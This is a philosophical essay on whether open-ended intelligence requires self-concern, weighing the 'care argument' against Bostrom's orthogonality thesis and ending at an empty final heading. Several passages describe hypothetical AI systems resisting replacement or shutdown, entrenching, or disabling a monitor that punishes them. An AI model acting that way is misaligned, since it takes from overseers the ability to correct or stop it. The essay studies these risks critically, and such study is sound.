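# Self-Concern as an Added Goal Rather than a Restriction on Final Goals

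## The argument that relevance needs self-concern, and the reply

An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, such as freedom from pain. Its instrumental goals are the things it wants only because they serve a final goal, as money does for most people. Much writing about advanced artificial intelligence starts from the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that a mind of more or less any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. A separate tradition runs from phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience as people live it) into theoretical biology. Its adherents hold that a mind can tell what matters in an open-ended world only if its own continued existence is at stake for it. If they are right, a highly capable mind would have to care about its own persistence, so it could not have just any final goal.

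One reply is that this argument weakens the orthogonality thesis very little, because a mind could care about itself to some degree and still have any other goals at all. Whether the reply works depends on what self-concern is and how it affects the mind's other goals.

### The relevance problem

The relevance problem is to explain how any mind picks out the few facts and options that matter from the unbounded number that might. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus 2007) gives the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor will usually look at the horse's age, its past performance, its jockey and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and sometimes such a fact decides the race. Nobody could list all these facts in advance, and a bettor who checked everything she knew for relevance to the race would never place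 the bet. Experienced handicappers can still recognise such a fact when they come across it.

Philosophers often call the relevance problem the "frame problem". In its narrow sense, the frame problem is how a program determines which of its stored facts still hold when something in the world changes. In its wide sense, it is the relevance problem, which Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act with a sensitivity to relevance that shifts with context.

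Hubert Dreyfus, who taught Heidegger's philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, used the problem to object to the artificial intelligence of the day. Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, expected that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus thought that storing the facts was easy, but that the machine would be unable to identify which ones were relevant to its situation. Minsky's answer was the "frame", a description of a typical situation, such as a birthday party, which lists the facts that normally matter there. But to recognise that it is at a birthday party, the machine must first identify the relevant features of the scene. It needs a second frame to do that, a third to select the second, and so on. Programmers of the 1960s and early 1970s avoided this regress by restricting their programs to "micro-worlds", artificial situations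 with few possibly relevant features. According to Dreyfus, nobody managed to extend their methods to everyday life.

Later researchers tried to do without stored descriptions. Rodney Brooks built robots that relied on their sensors instead of an internal model, and Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a computer game by responding to the roles objects had in the play. Dreyfus thinks both avoided the problem, because the designers had already decided what could be relevant. He has more hope for the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which past success and failure change how an animal perceives its whole surroundings. People seem to learn relevance in a similar way. In a classroom, they ignore the chalk marks on the desks and pay attention to the ones on the blackboard without having to work out that they should.

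Dreyfus finds a gap even there, because what strikes an animal as significant depends on its needs, its size and its ways of moving. A programmer would therefore have to add "a model of a body very much like ours", with desires, pleasures and pains. Dreyfus is claiming here that relevance depends on needs, but not that all needs go back to survival.

John Haugeland, another philosopher who drew on Heidegger, made a related point in a 1979 essay on natural language. "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn", he wrote, in a line Rousse (2026) quotes in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*. Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI* retell an example from the argument behind the remark. A friend of Haugeland's kept a white rat. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement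 might have crushed it. She very sheepishly let the jeans down and pulled out the rat, and the passers-by applauded. A translator putting the story into German has to choose among words for "sheepish" that suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Only someone who sees that the incident was embarrassing will choose well, and embarrassment makes sense only to a being whose sense of itself matters to it and can be injured. The self that matters in this story is a social one, since only the rat's life is in danger.

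Rousse states the idea more generally. Caring, in this broad sense, means that persons, events and projects matter to someone at all. Without it, nothing would be more important to a person than anything else. Caring of this kind is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations as much as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its own. So even if a capable mind must care about something, this account does not imply that it must care about anything good.

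### A stake in going on existing

Hans Jonas, who had studied under Heidegger, complained that Heidegger's account of care says too little about the body and never traces care back to physical needs such as nourishment, although "the world can be 'at hand' only for a being who possesses hands". The passage appears in *Hans Jonas’ Philosophy of the Organism* (Lutterworth Press, 2013).

Jonas's own account begins with metabolism. Unlike a stone, which persists without doing anything, an organism constantly replaces its matter and lasts only as long as this exchange with its surroundings continues. According to EBSCO's *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas*, Jonas holds that living things have an interest in preserving their own existence, and that their striving to sustain metabolism is the evidence for it. An organism has a stake in the world because it must act to go on existing. Jonas called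 the constant need to do physical work the "thermodynamic predicament" of life, and the degree of independence that an organism gains by this work "needful freedom".

This predicament is usually called precariousness, the condition of a system that ceases to exist unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. A living cell is precarious because its parts depend on each other. Its metabolism makes the proteins and lipids that form its membrane and transporters, which keep the cell's interior tightly regulated. The proteins fold into their working shapes only in that regulated interior, so if one part of the cycle stops for long, the others break down. Biologists call this self-manufacture autopoiesis. A candle flame also lasts only while it burns fuel, but it does not make and maintain working parts, and writers who follow Jonas do not attribute goals to it.

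When water holds more sugar on one side than on the other, a bacterium can move toward the higher concentration by changing how often it alters the motion of its flagella, the threads that drive it. It moves away from toxins in the same way. Chemically, the sugar is just another molecule in the water, and it is food only in relation to something that has to keep its metabolism going. Enactivists, who hold that mind grows out of the self-maintaining activity of living bodies, say that an organism is sense-making when it treats things as good or bad for its own continuation.

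The bacterium's sense-making is a habit that evolved through trial and error over countless generations, as Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. It does not require the bacterium to intend or be aware of anything, and it can fail, since outside the laboratory there is not always food at the top of the gradient. But they count it as a solution to the relevance problem on a very small scale. Of all the differences in its surroundings, the bacterium responds to some of those that affect its survival.

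### Goals imposed from outside

Johannes Jaeger and his co-authors build on this to distinguish organisms from algorithms, using the terms "large world" and "small world", which go back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, someone has already defined every problem, possible move and outcome, as in chess. Organisms live in a large world, where most problems are undefined and clues are scarce and often misleading.

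They argue that no formal search can get an agent from the large world to a small one. Nobody could list beforehand all the features that might be relevant, and the relevant ones share no property that a program could use to find them. Deciding how to limit the search is itself a problem of relevance, which would need its own search, and so on without end. This is a more general form of Dreyfus's regress of frames. Rules of thumb do not help either, because an agent has to classify its situation before it can know which rule applies.

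Jaeger and colleagues add an argument about motive to their argument about computation. In their view, a feature of a situation is relevant to an agent if it helps or hinders the agent's goals, so nothing can be relevant to a being that has no goals. An agent also needs something to drive it to pursue its goals. They concede that a designer can give a machine a motive that imitates some aspects of an organism's, but hold that "true internal motivation can only arise from precariousness".

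Jaeger (2023) had drawn the consequence for machines in an earlier essay of his own, *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, where he writes that an algorithm's "goals are ultimately always imposed from outside". A programmer or designer provides the objective, the data and the computing environment, and Jaeger thinks this holds even when the objective is as general as learning correlations in text to complete phrases. An algorithm also doesn't have to do anything to last, since its users can store, erase and reload it as often as they like and it will run as well as before. An organism's primary goal, by contrast, is to stay alive, and nobody set it that goal. Jaeger allows exceptions. Most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so to benefit offspring, relatives or others of their species, and he treats human suicide as a peculiar case that takes considerable effort against an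 innate instinct.

The argument about motive does not depend on the argument about computation. One could believe that relevance is fully computable and still believe that only a system with something to lose would compute it for itself. The case against arbitrary final goals requires only the part about motive, specifically the claim that any mind with open-ended competence, however acquired, cares about its own persistence. It does not require Jaeger's own conclusion that artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come out of the present algorithmic approach.

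López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, accept the contrast between inner and outer purposes but draw a less sharp line between organisms and machines than Jaeger does. They agree that a user or designer assigns a hammer its function, while an organism's parts maintain the whole that keeps them working. But they treat this as one of several distinguishing features, and deny that it is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. This leaves open whether an artificial mind could have a stake of its own.

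### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) reaches his thesis without discussing metabolism. He argues that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". If intelligence and final goals were the two axes of a graph, nearly every point would represent a possible agent, subject to some weak constraints. By intelligence he means roughly instrumental rationality, the ability to predict, plan and find means to one's ends. Such a planner can work for any end. His examples are an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, one that calculates the digits of pi for ever, and one that maximises the number of paperclips.

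The thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume is right, a mind could learn everything about the world and still want only to count sand. But Bostrom does not rest the thesis on Hume's view. The thesis would also hold, for example, if an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override any motives its beliefs produced.

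A companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's main example is survival. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if it continues to exist, so the sand-counter has a reason to avoid destruction even if it does not care about itself.

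An agent with instrumental self-preservation values its survival as a means to its other goals, while an agent with self-concern cares about its own persistence for its own sake. The two can look alike for a long time. Suppose a mind wants theorems to be proved, and its makers offer to replace it with a successor that would prove twice as many. If it values its survival only as a means, it should agree, but if it also has self-concern, it has something to lose by agreeing and may refuse. Bostrom notes that for software that can copy itself or change bodies, preserving one particular self need not have much instrumental value. Such an agent has more reason to protect its goals.

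### The care argument

Together, the claims of Dreyfus, Haugeland, Jonas and Jaeger yield what may be called the care argument, though none of them puts it in quite this form.

1. An agent with open-ended competence, meaning one that copes with situations nobody specified for it in advance, must solve the relevance problem.
2. An agent can solve the relevance problem only if things matter to the agent itself, and not merely to the people who built it or use it.
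3. Things matter to an agent itself only if its own continued existence is at stake for it, so that it cares about persisting for its own sake.
4. Therefore an agent with open-ended competence has self-concern.
5. Self-concern is a final goal.
6. Therefore an agent with open-ended competence cannot have final goals that leave self-concern out.

Line 6 conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom allows for a superintelligence that cares about nothing for its own sake except grains of sand, but line 6 implies that no such superintelligence is possible, at least if a superintelligence has to cope with an open-ended world.

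Premise 1 comes from Dreyfus. All four writers support premise 2, though Francis Heylighen's account of relevance in language models bears on whether it is true. Premise 3 comes from Jonas and from Jaeger and colleagues. Precariousness is about how a system holds together, and self-concern is about what it cares about, so a defender of the premise has to explain why precariousness leads to self-concern. Jonas links them through the organism's striving.

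The premises are about what an agent must have to cope with the world. Bostrom expects superintelligent agents to be good at this, so the argument is harder for him to set aside than one that depends on how intelligence is defined. Jaeger also counts setting one's own goals among the marks of general intelligence, and on that definition a machine with imposed goals would not be generally intelligent, whatever it could do. But Bostrom could simply answer that he was using the word differently.

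A defender of the care argument also cannot replace self-concern with instrumental self-preservation. To want to survive for the sake of its theorems, an agent must first work out that its survival affects them. That is already a judgement of relevance, and self-concern was supposed to explain the ability to make such judgements.

### The added-goal reply

If the care argument is sound through line 6, it rules out minds with no self-concern. It doesn't restrict what else a mind may want, and the added-goal reply starts from this point.

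A mind could want to prove theorems and also want to persist, each for its own sake. Because it wants to persist, it has the kind of stake in the world that premise 3 requires. It notices when its power supply is failing, and it treats some events as threats and others as opportunities. Once it is secure enough, it proves theorems, which it values whether or not they help it survive. The reply should work just as well if the theorems are replaced with grains of sand or paperclips, because the desire to persist, which satisfies premise 3, is unchanged. The mind's goal combines self-concern, S, with some other final goal, G. The care argument requires S, but if the reply is right, G can be more or less anything, and the orthogonality thesis holds with a small amendment.

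This form of the reply combines ideas from writers who seldom address each other. Bostrom comes close to it when he distinguishes the two ways of valuing survival. He says that humans often seem to place some final value on their own survival, but that this is "not a necessary feature of artificial agents". He evidently thinks a designer can include self-concern or leave it out without changing the rest of the agent. On the other side, Jaeger and colleagues support the reply in part by granting that even very simple organisms have several goals at once, that these can conflict, and that the same goal can matter more in one situation than in another. For example, a bacterium may find a nutrient and a toxin in the same place, so that its signals of attraction and avoidance conflict. But both signals serve the bacterium's survival, unlike a wish to prove theorems for their own sake. The example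 therefore shows that an organism can have several goals at once, but not that one of them can be arbitrary.

One could say that an agent that wants to prove theorems and to persist has an arbitrary final goal, because it could have wanted anything else in place of the theorems. One could also say that a thesis about final goals covers everything an agent wants for its own sake, so an agent that must want to persist is not free in that respect, even if its other goals are arbitrary. The answer depends largely on how strictly one reads Bostrom's "more or less" and on the qualifications he attaches to the thesis.

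Another doubt is whether the reply can coherently treat self-concern as one goal alongside others, such as proving theorems. Some enactivists, among them Ezequiel Di Paolo, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, would object that the relevant kind of concern is part of how a system is organised, and that a designer cannot add it to a finished agent as one more goal. If they are right, the theorem-prover could be programmed with a reward for staying switched on and still have no stake in anything.

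A mixture of goals that is coherent at the start may not last. The theorem-prover could become so occupied with its own safety that self-concern settles nearly every choice and the theorems only break ties, which we can call domination. Self-concern could also change the content of the other goal, which we can call reshaping. The mind would prove theorems as busily as before, but its idea of which ones are worth proving would gradually shift towards those that help keep it running. Reshaping would be harder to notice from outside, since the mind would still spend its time on mathematics.

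## Whether a goal with self-concern added is still an arbitrary goal

Nobody defends the orthogonality thesis for every goal. Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, argues for it at length but concedes that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be an idiot may start out clever, but it won't stay clever for long, and it is hard to see how it became clever. An agent may also want to prove a statement that it could not prove if it were more intelligent. Armstrong sets such goals aside, along with goals so complicated that the agent would need five years each time it consulted them.

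Bostrom makes similar exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex motivations. An agent has a motivation only if its decisions draw on it, and that takes processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid "might not remain intelligent for very long". Bostrom called these constraints weak in 2012. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that he dropped the word in his 2014 book, though he still wrote that the constraints must not obscure the basic point. The essay argues that they defeat that point, because they rule out indefinitely many pairings of goal and intelligence. This objection would be fair if Bostrom's claim were about all goals, but it is about "more or less" all of them, and the essay accepts that possible minds could have far more varied goals than people would guess from knowing humans and animals.

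Self-concern does not fit easily on the same list of qualifications, though a defender of the thesis might want to add it. Bostrom's exceptions rule out a few peculiar goals, whereas a requirement of self-concern rules out every goal that lacks it, including those in Bostrom's own examples, such as the sand-counter's. He also says that an artificial mind need not care intrinsically about food, energy or bodily injury, "not even to the slightest degree". That claim is hard to maintain if every capable mind must have even a trace of self-concern.

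### In every environment, or in some

The orthogonality thesis is also ambiguous about which environments it covers. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong reading from a weak one. On the strong reading, more or less any goal can be combined with more or less any level of intelligence in any environment. On the weak reading, each such pair is possible in at least one environment.

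Their own counterexamples affect only the strong reading. A paperclip-maximiser that is by far the most powerful agent around can keep its goal. If it has a few powerful neighbours, it may do better by visibly rewriting its goal so that they believe its promises and threats. Among many equal rivals on the edge of survival, it would have to give up nearly all of its original goal.

The care argument, if sound, also refutes the weak reading. A mind has or lacks open-ended competence regardless of its environment. If this competence requires self-concern, then no environment contains a sand-counter that has the competence and cares only about sand. The argument concerns minds that act in the open world, as Bostrom's superintelligences are supposed to, so a chess program that plays superbly in its closed world with no stake in anything is not a counterexample.

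The care argument is still far from showing that all capable minds want the same things. Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for the superintelligences people might build. "Incompleteness" means that none of them could have certain goals, and "convergence" means that all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals. The care argument establishes incompleteness at most, because capable minds would share one part of their goals and nothing so far limits the rest.

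### What adding a goal does to the range of goals

A little algebra makes this precise. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, represents an agent's desires as a function that gives each way the world could turn out a number, which is higher the better that outcome satisfies the agent. Let G(x) be the score of outcome x according to the arbitrary goal. Let S(x) be its score according to self-concern, say 1 if the agent persists and 0 if it does not. A mixed goal in which self-concern has weight w is then

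U(x) = (1 − w)·G(x) + w·S(x), with 0 < w < 1.

If two goals, G₁ and G₂, produce the same U for fixed w and S, then (1 − w)G₁ + w·S = (1 − w)G₂ + w·S. Subtracting w·S from both sides and dividing by 1 − w gives G₁ = G₂. Different goals therefore produce different mixtures, so there are as many mixed goals as pure ones.

Agents with different scores can still make all the same choices, because an agent's preferences depend only on the relative sizes of the differences between scores. Two different goals could therefore lead to the same choices once self-concern is added to each, but only if at least one of the goals already includes an attitude to the agent's own persistence. Counting sand and proving theorems include no such attitude, so a sand-counter with self-concern and a theorem-prover with self-concern remain different agents. Adding self-concern therefore preserves the variety that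 Bostrom cares about, although no mind on this list wants only sand.

The algebra also shows a difficulty for the reply. If G can be anything, it can include a dislike of persisting that exactly cancels S. Let w be 0.1, and let G be the sand-counting goal with a penalty of 1/9 for each outcome in which the agent persists. The penalty contributes 0.9 × (−1/9) = −0.1 and self-concern contributes +0.1, so the agent behaves exactly like a sand-counter that doesn't care whether it lives. A care theorist would surely say that such an agent has no stake in the world, even though its formula includes self-concern. Excluding such an agent requires restricting G after all.

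### Three grades of restriction

How much of G the care argument restricts depends on what self-concern has to do for the mind. There are three possibilities:

1. The mind needs S in addition to G, and any G will do.
2. The mind needs S, and G must not conflict with the mind's persistence.
3. Nothing can matter to the mind unless its significance comes from S, so S limits what G can be.

If the mind merely needs S in addition to G, the added-goal reply succeeds. Armstrong sketches how one might build such a mind by putting two agents with different goals into a single algorithm and giving them a method for negotiating a joint objective. He expects little loss of ability, since committees of two can work very well towards common goals. One agent could want to persist and the other could want theorems. A care theorist would doubt that the second agent could cope with the world alone, but the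 combination has a stake that this agent lacks. Armstrong's proposal is only a sketch, but that may be enough to support a thesis about which minds are possible.

If G must not conflict with persistence, the reply can't cover every goal, and not all the goals it leaves out are as odd as the wish to be stupid. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose to make advanced AI safe by giving it shutdown as its only final goal. Its makers would block shutdown until it had done useful work, for example by locking the off-button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offering access in exchange for completed tasks. If the system learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of using the skill on people. Their proposal is for systems that can plan strategically across a wide range of tasks. If such a system must have self-concern, shutdown cannot be its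 only final goal.

The machine could perhaps have self-concern and a stronger wish for shutdown. People sometimes die for a cause even though they want to live, so the two wishes are not contradictory. But self-concern would still give the machine a standing reason to hesitate about shutdown, which is what its designers were trying to avoid.

Self-concern could also make an agent less indifferent to whether it is shut down. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the task of designing agents that pursue their goals competently, shut down when someone presses a button, and don't try to prevent or cause the button press. He proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause it. Self-concern would make the design task harder because it adds a reason to prevent the press.

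The reply fails if all significance has to come from S. Cannon comes close to this position in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. He reasons that what an entity values depends on what is relevant to it, which in turn depends on the kind of being it is. An organism is a being that has to keep itself going. On the usual picture of AI, by contrast, the problem a machine has to solve determines what is relevant to it. If Cannon's picture holds without exception, a mind could value theorems or grains of sand only through some connection with its own persistence. Whether the enactivists are right that self-concern is the source of all significance is a question about how concern arises. If they are right, G is no longer arbitrary.

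Even then, the mind's behaviour might be nearly as variable as Bostrom supposes. Armstrong points out that someone with a gun to their head will do almost anything, and that the gun makes them no less intelligent. He imagines a machine that combines a capable agent, which values its own preservation above everything else, with a simple monitor that measures progress towards some goal and punishes or erases the agent if progress stops. The whole machine then works towards that goal, whatever it is. If the goal is to make paperclips, anyone watching would see the machine making them. Strictly, this doesn't rescue the orthogonality thesis for the capable agent, since its final goal is survival and the paperclips are a means. The arrangement is also limited to goals that the monitor can check, and a clever agent that wants only to survive has a strong reason to disable the monitor.

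### Whether a very small weight would do

If self-concern has to be there, a designer might include as little of it as possible, say with a weight of one part in a thousand. In most situations the theorem-prover would then choose as if it cared only about theorems, though how often such a small weight decides a choice also depends on how much is at stake. This leaves G nearly intact and satisfies line 4 of the care argument, which says that an agent with open-ended competence has self-concern.

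It is less clear how such a faint concern would help the mind tell what matters, which is what self-concern was supposed to explain. Nearly everything this mind has to notice is about theorems, such as a gap in a proof or a lemma that might be useful elsewhere, and a slight preference for staying alive does not obviously help with any of it. If it does help, would a weight of one in a billion help just as much? If so, why would a weight of zero leave the mind unable to tell what matters? The care argument leaves these questions open, because its third premise is that an agent must care about persisting, with no amount specified.

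A care theorist might answer that a concern can have little weight in decisions and still affect perception. A firefighter who would readily die for the people in a burning building still flinches from a falling beam. Her concern for her own survival has little effect on what she decides to do, but it constantly influences what she notices. This seems right, and a mind could have the same structure. But then the small weight of self-concern no longer guarantees that G is intact. If self-concern determines what the mind notices, it may also determine which theorems seem worth proving, even if it rarely decides a choice between theorems and survival.

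So the reply works with a small weight on self-concern only if the care argument requires just that some self-concern be present. Although this version of the argument is the easiest to satisfy, it is the least plausible because it makes so much depend on something that has so little effect.

### Survival as a means

Perhaps nobody needs to add self-concern. Stephen Omohundro, whose work Bostrom builds on, argued that advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency, which he called a "drive". Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word, noting that nearly everyone has a reason to file a tax return and nobody would call this a drive. In a passage that Cannon quotes at length, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and concludes that designers don't need to build self-preservation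 in. If almost any goal already gives an agent a reason to survive, that reason might be all the stake that the care argument requires, and G could be as arbitrary as before.

The care theorist answered that seeing this reason already requires a sense of what is relevant. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give the fullest version of this point, though with a different target. A chess program knows nothing of the world beyond the board. To realise that it will lose if someone cuts the power, it must consider things outside the game and see that electricity is relevant to chess. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out a fixed order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. Any machine that realises it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead is already reasoning as the general does.

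Müller and Cannon then ask why a machine that can realise this much would not also realise that it should reflect on its goals. Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that all of the machine's reasoning, including its reasoning about the power supply, serves the goal it started with. A Go-playing machine could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means fewer games won, it would correctly conclude that killing everyone would not be bad, and more intelligence would make it less likely to get this wrong. A machine can therefore reason very broadly about its situation without acquiring a new final goal.

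Häggström is persuasive about final goals, but he does not explain how the machine comes to take the wide view. He assumes the machine is already superintelligent and asks what it would conclude, whereas the care theorist asks how anything could become superintelligent. The care theorist is right on this point, and instrumental self-preservation cannot be what makes a sense of relevance possible.

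It doesn't follow that self-concern makes judging relevance possible. An animal that wants to live has to tell which things around it affect its survival, just as a chess player has to tell which things affect the game. If every such judgement needed a prior one, the animal could never make its first judgement either. The care theorist will say that a bacterium doesn't have to work out that sugar is good for it, because evolution has built in the response. But training might build into a machine a similar response to whatever affects its theorems, without giving it a wish to live. The regress is a problem for any agent that has to reason its way to relevance from nothing, whether or not it cares about itself.

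### How strong the instrumental pull is

Survival may also be a less widely useful means than Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell suppose. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing, and treats her desires as a random draw from all possible ones. He assumes that we expect her to give every outcome the same score, that her actual score for an outcome is as likely to lie a given distance above that expected score as below it, and that her scores for different outcomes are independent of one another. He then proves that, in a one-off decision between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one keeps her alive and the other destroys her. This is because every set of desires that favours one act has an equally likely mirror image that favours the other.

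Later choices change the odds somewhat. If Sia lives, she can pick the best of several futures, and if she dies there is only one. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to choose acts that leave more choices open, acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, acts that preserve her present desires. But he denies that these tendencies amount to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives a round, she faces the same two options again. Most of the plans she could adopt begin with a round of roulette, because only playing leads to further choices. If her desires are random, she is therefore much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

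Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives survival more support. He measures an agent's power by the range of "lotteries", or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, while a surviving agent can get roughly the same one by doing nothing and can also bring about others. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is strictly more likely to choose a larger set of lotteries than a smaller set contained within it. The agent is almost certain to choose the larger set if it extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as he thinks it typically does for survival. He calls this "some vindication" of survival as a convergent goal.

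The proof assumes that dying and standing idle are equivalent, which is false for an agent that cares about the difference. It also assumes that an agent gives up nothing by surviving, though Tarsney himself notes that most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic worry that arguments of this kind need an account of what it is to promote a goal. Survival is probably a convergent goal in simple cases, but the instrumental reason to survive is too weak and too dependent on the situation to substitute for self-concern in every capable mind.

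This means the restriction on goals that conflict with persistence rules out more goals than it seemed to. By Gallow's measure, half of all possible desires favour death in a one-off choice between living and dying, and a small weight on S would change few of them. But nobody builds machines by drawing desires at random, and Gallow sets aside the possibility that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. Most of the tasks people have in mind, such as proving theorems for years, require the machine to keep running, and Bostrom's argument works well enough for goals of that kind.

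### What this means for AI risk

The orthogonality thesis worries people because it implies that a machine's intelligence doesn't guarantee harmless goals. Adding self-concern to the machine's goal does little to change this. Miller and colleagues imagine a person who can argue for her life before a paperclip-maximiser uses her atoms. The only argument that would count is that sparing her would lead to more paperclips. If the machine also wants to live, she can also argue that sparing her would help it survive, but neither argument appeals to her own interests.

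Self-concern could well make things worse. A theorem-prover that also wants to live has a reason to resist replacement and a task it can never finish. Goldstein and Robinson describe how a machine told to make a thousand paperclips might keep using resources forever, because it can never be quite certain that it has made them. They call this "entrenchment" and expect little of it from a machine that wants to shut down. But a machine that wants to persist always has some risk of destruction left to reduce.

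Having something to lose would make a machine easier to control only while someone else could threaten it, as in Armstrong's example of the gun. The worry about superintelligence is largely that nobody would be able to make such a threat.

Cannon offers a different hope, based on the strictest version of the care argument. If what matters to a mind depends on the kind of being it is, then machines built with bodies and vulnerabilities like ours might find the same things relevant as we do. Giving a theorem-prover a wish to live would not achieve this. Cannon does not claim that even machines built like us would be safe, since human beings are about as alike as any creatures could be and have still built nuclear weapons to use on each other.

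## The objection that concern cannot be added as one more goal

According to the added-goal reply, a designer could add self-concern to an agent that already works. Ezequiel Di Paolo, an enactivist who has also built simulated robots, thinks this is wrong about what concern is. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), which updates a chapter from 2003, he considers what robots lack that even simple animals have, and writes that the answer is "definitely not of the additive kind".

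Di Paolo objects to the "value system", a component that some roboticists build into machines that learn. It turns sensor readings into a signal that counts as good or bad, and the robot adjusts its behaviour to get more of the good signal. Di Paolo does not believe that such a component gives a robot any values. He says nobody can ever train an animal to treat a threat to its own existence as a reward. An engineer can easily do this to a robot with the mixed goal (1 − w)·G + w·S by changing the plus sign to a minus, and the robot will then seek its own destruction as skilfully as it used to avoid it. If Di Paolo is right, a trainer cannot make an equivalent change in an animal.

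Di Paolo's claim about training is hard to test. A gun dog learns to welcome the sound of shots, which frightens many other dogs, but the shots do not endanger it. If an animal learned to welcome something that was killing it, Di Paolo could say that the animal did not treat it as a threat. The claim makes more sense as one about where the standard of good and bad comes from. If a biologist rewired a bacterium's receptors so that it swam towards a toxin, the toxin would still be bad for the bacterium, whereas when the robot with the minus sign drives off a ledge, the loss is its owner's.

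Even so, a final goal is what an agent wants, and the rewired bacterium wants the toxin, if it wants anything. A system can apparently have a stake in continuing to exist without pursuing its own survival. Enactivists have to explain how that stake becomes a concern.

### Robots with hunger and thirst

Froese and Ziemke (2009) develop the objection in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, starting from robots in which sensing and moving form a closed loop, so that each action changes what the robot senses and therefore what it does next. Brooks's robots work this way, and so does a thermostat. We can describe a thermostat as trying to keep the room warm, but that goal belongs to the people who made and set it. Behaviour that looks goal-directed therefore does not prove that the goal is the system's own.

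Giving the robot a motive as a remedy brings back Dreyfus's regress, because whatever a programmer adds to define relevance is just more meaningless facts. A value system produces a signal and contains no facts or rules, but Froese and Ziemke think this difference is superficial. They discuss a robot of Domenico Parisi's that has two extra inputs, standing for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but they say it is at best a metaphor to explain its behaviour by a desire to drink and stop being thirsty. "Thirst" is Parisi's name for a number, and the robot would behave in exactly the same way if he had called it something else.

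On this view, a value system only complicates the function that leads from the robot's sensors to its motors. If a simple thermostat has no concerns, a very complicated one has none either. Adding a wish to persist as one more term in a utility function would therefore not give the robot concerns, just as Parisi's thirst does not.

According to Froese and Ziemke, the machine lacks a certain way of existing. A robot is still the same robot when it is switched off or its battery is flat, which they call "being by being". An organism exists only as long as it keeps acting, which they call "being by doing". They take this contrast from Jonas, and they borrow an example from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. A watchmaker first makes the hands, springs and wheels and then fits them to a common centre, whereas a newt grows outwards from a single cell and forms its organs as it goes. If concern belongs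 to the newt's way of existing, it cannot be added the way a part can be added to a watch.

They then state two requirements for sense-making. The first, "constitutive autonomy", requires that a system's processes produce each other and together form a distinct unit, under conditions that would otherwise break it up. This gives only a crude standard of good and bad, because everything that leaves the system in existence is equally acceptable, and if an event destroys the system, nobody remains for whom it was bad. So they add Di Paolo's notion of "adaptivity". An adaptive system registers whether it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and acts to turn back. Adaptivity makes the stake something like a concern, and the rewired bacterium lacks it, at least where the toxin is involved.

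Adaptivity is also not enough without autonomy. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart imagined a robot that must keep moving around a table without falling off, and they were willing to call it cognitive. Froese and Ziemke add a rule that the robot must also stay on one side of the table. Even if the robot obeys, whether it crosses to the other side matters only to the experimenter. An arbitrary final goal seems much like this added rule.

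The regress is the weaker half of this case. An animal's thirst also reaches its brain as a signal, from cells that respond to the concentration of its blood. If a robot's signal is merely a number whose meaning someone else supplies, we need to explain why the animal's is different. The only available answer is that the animal's signal belongs to a body that would die without water. The case therefore depends entirely on the contrast between how animals and robots exist. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that their claim about this contrast, that a meaningful perspective is grounded in precarious metabolism, does not follow by logical necessity. They ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. That is a fair request, but they have not proved that a designer could not produce concern in some other way.

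### Survival as the mother of all values

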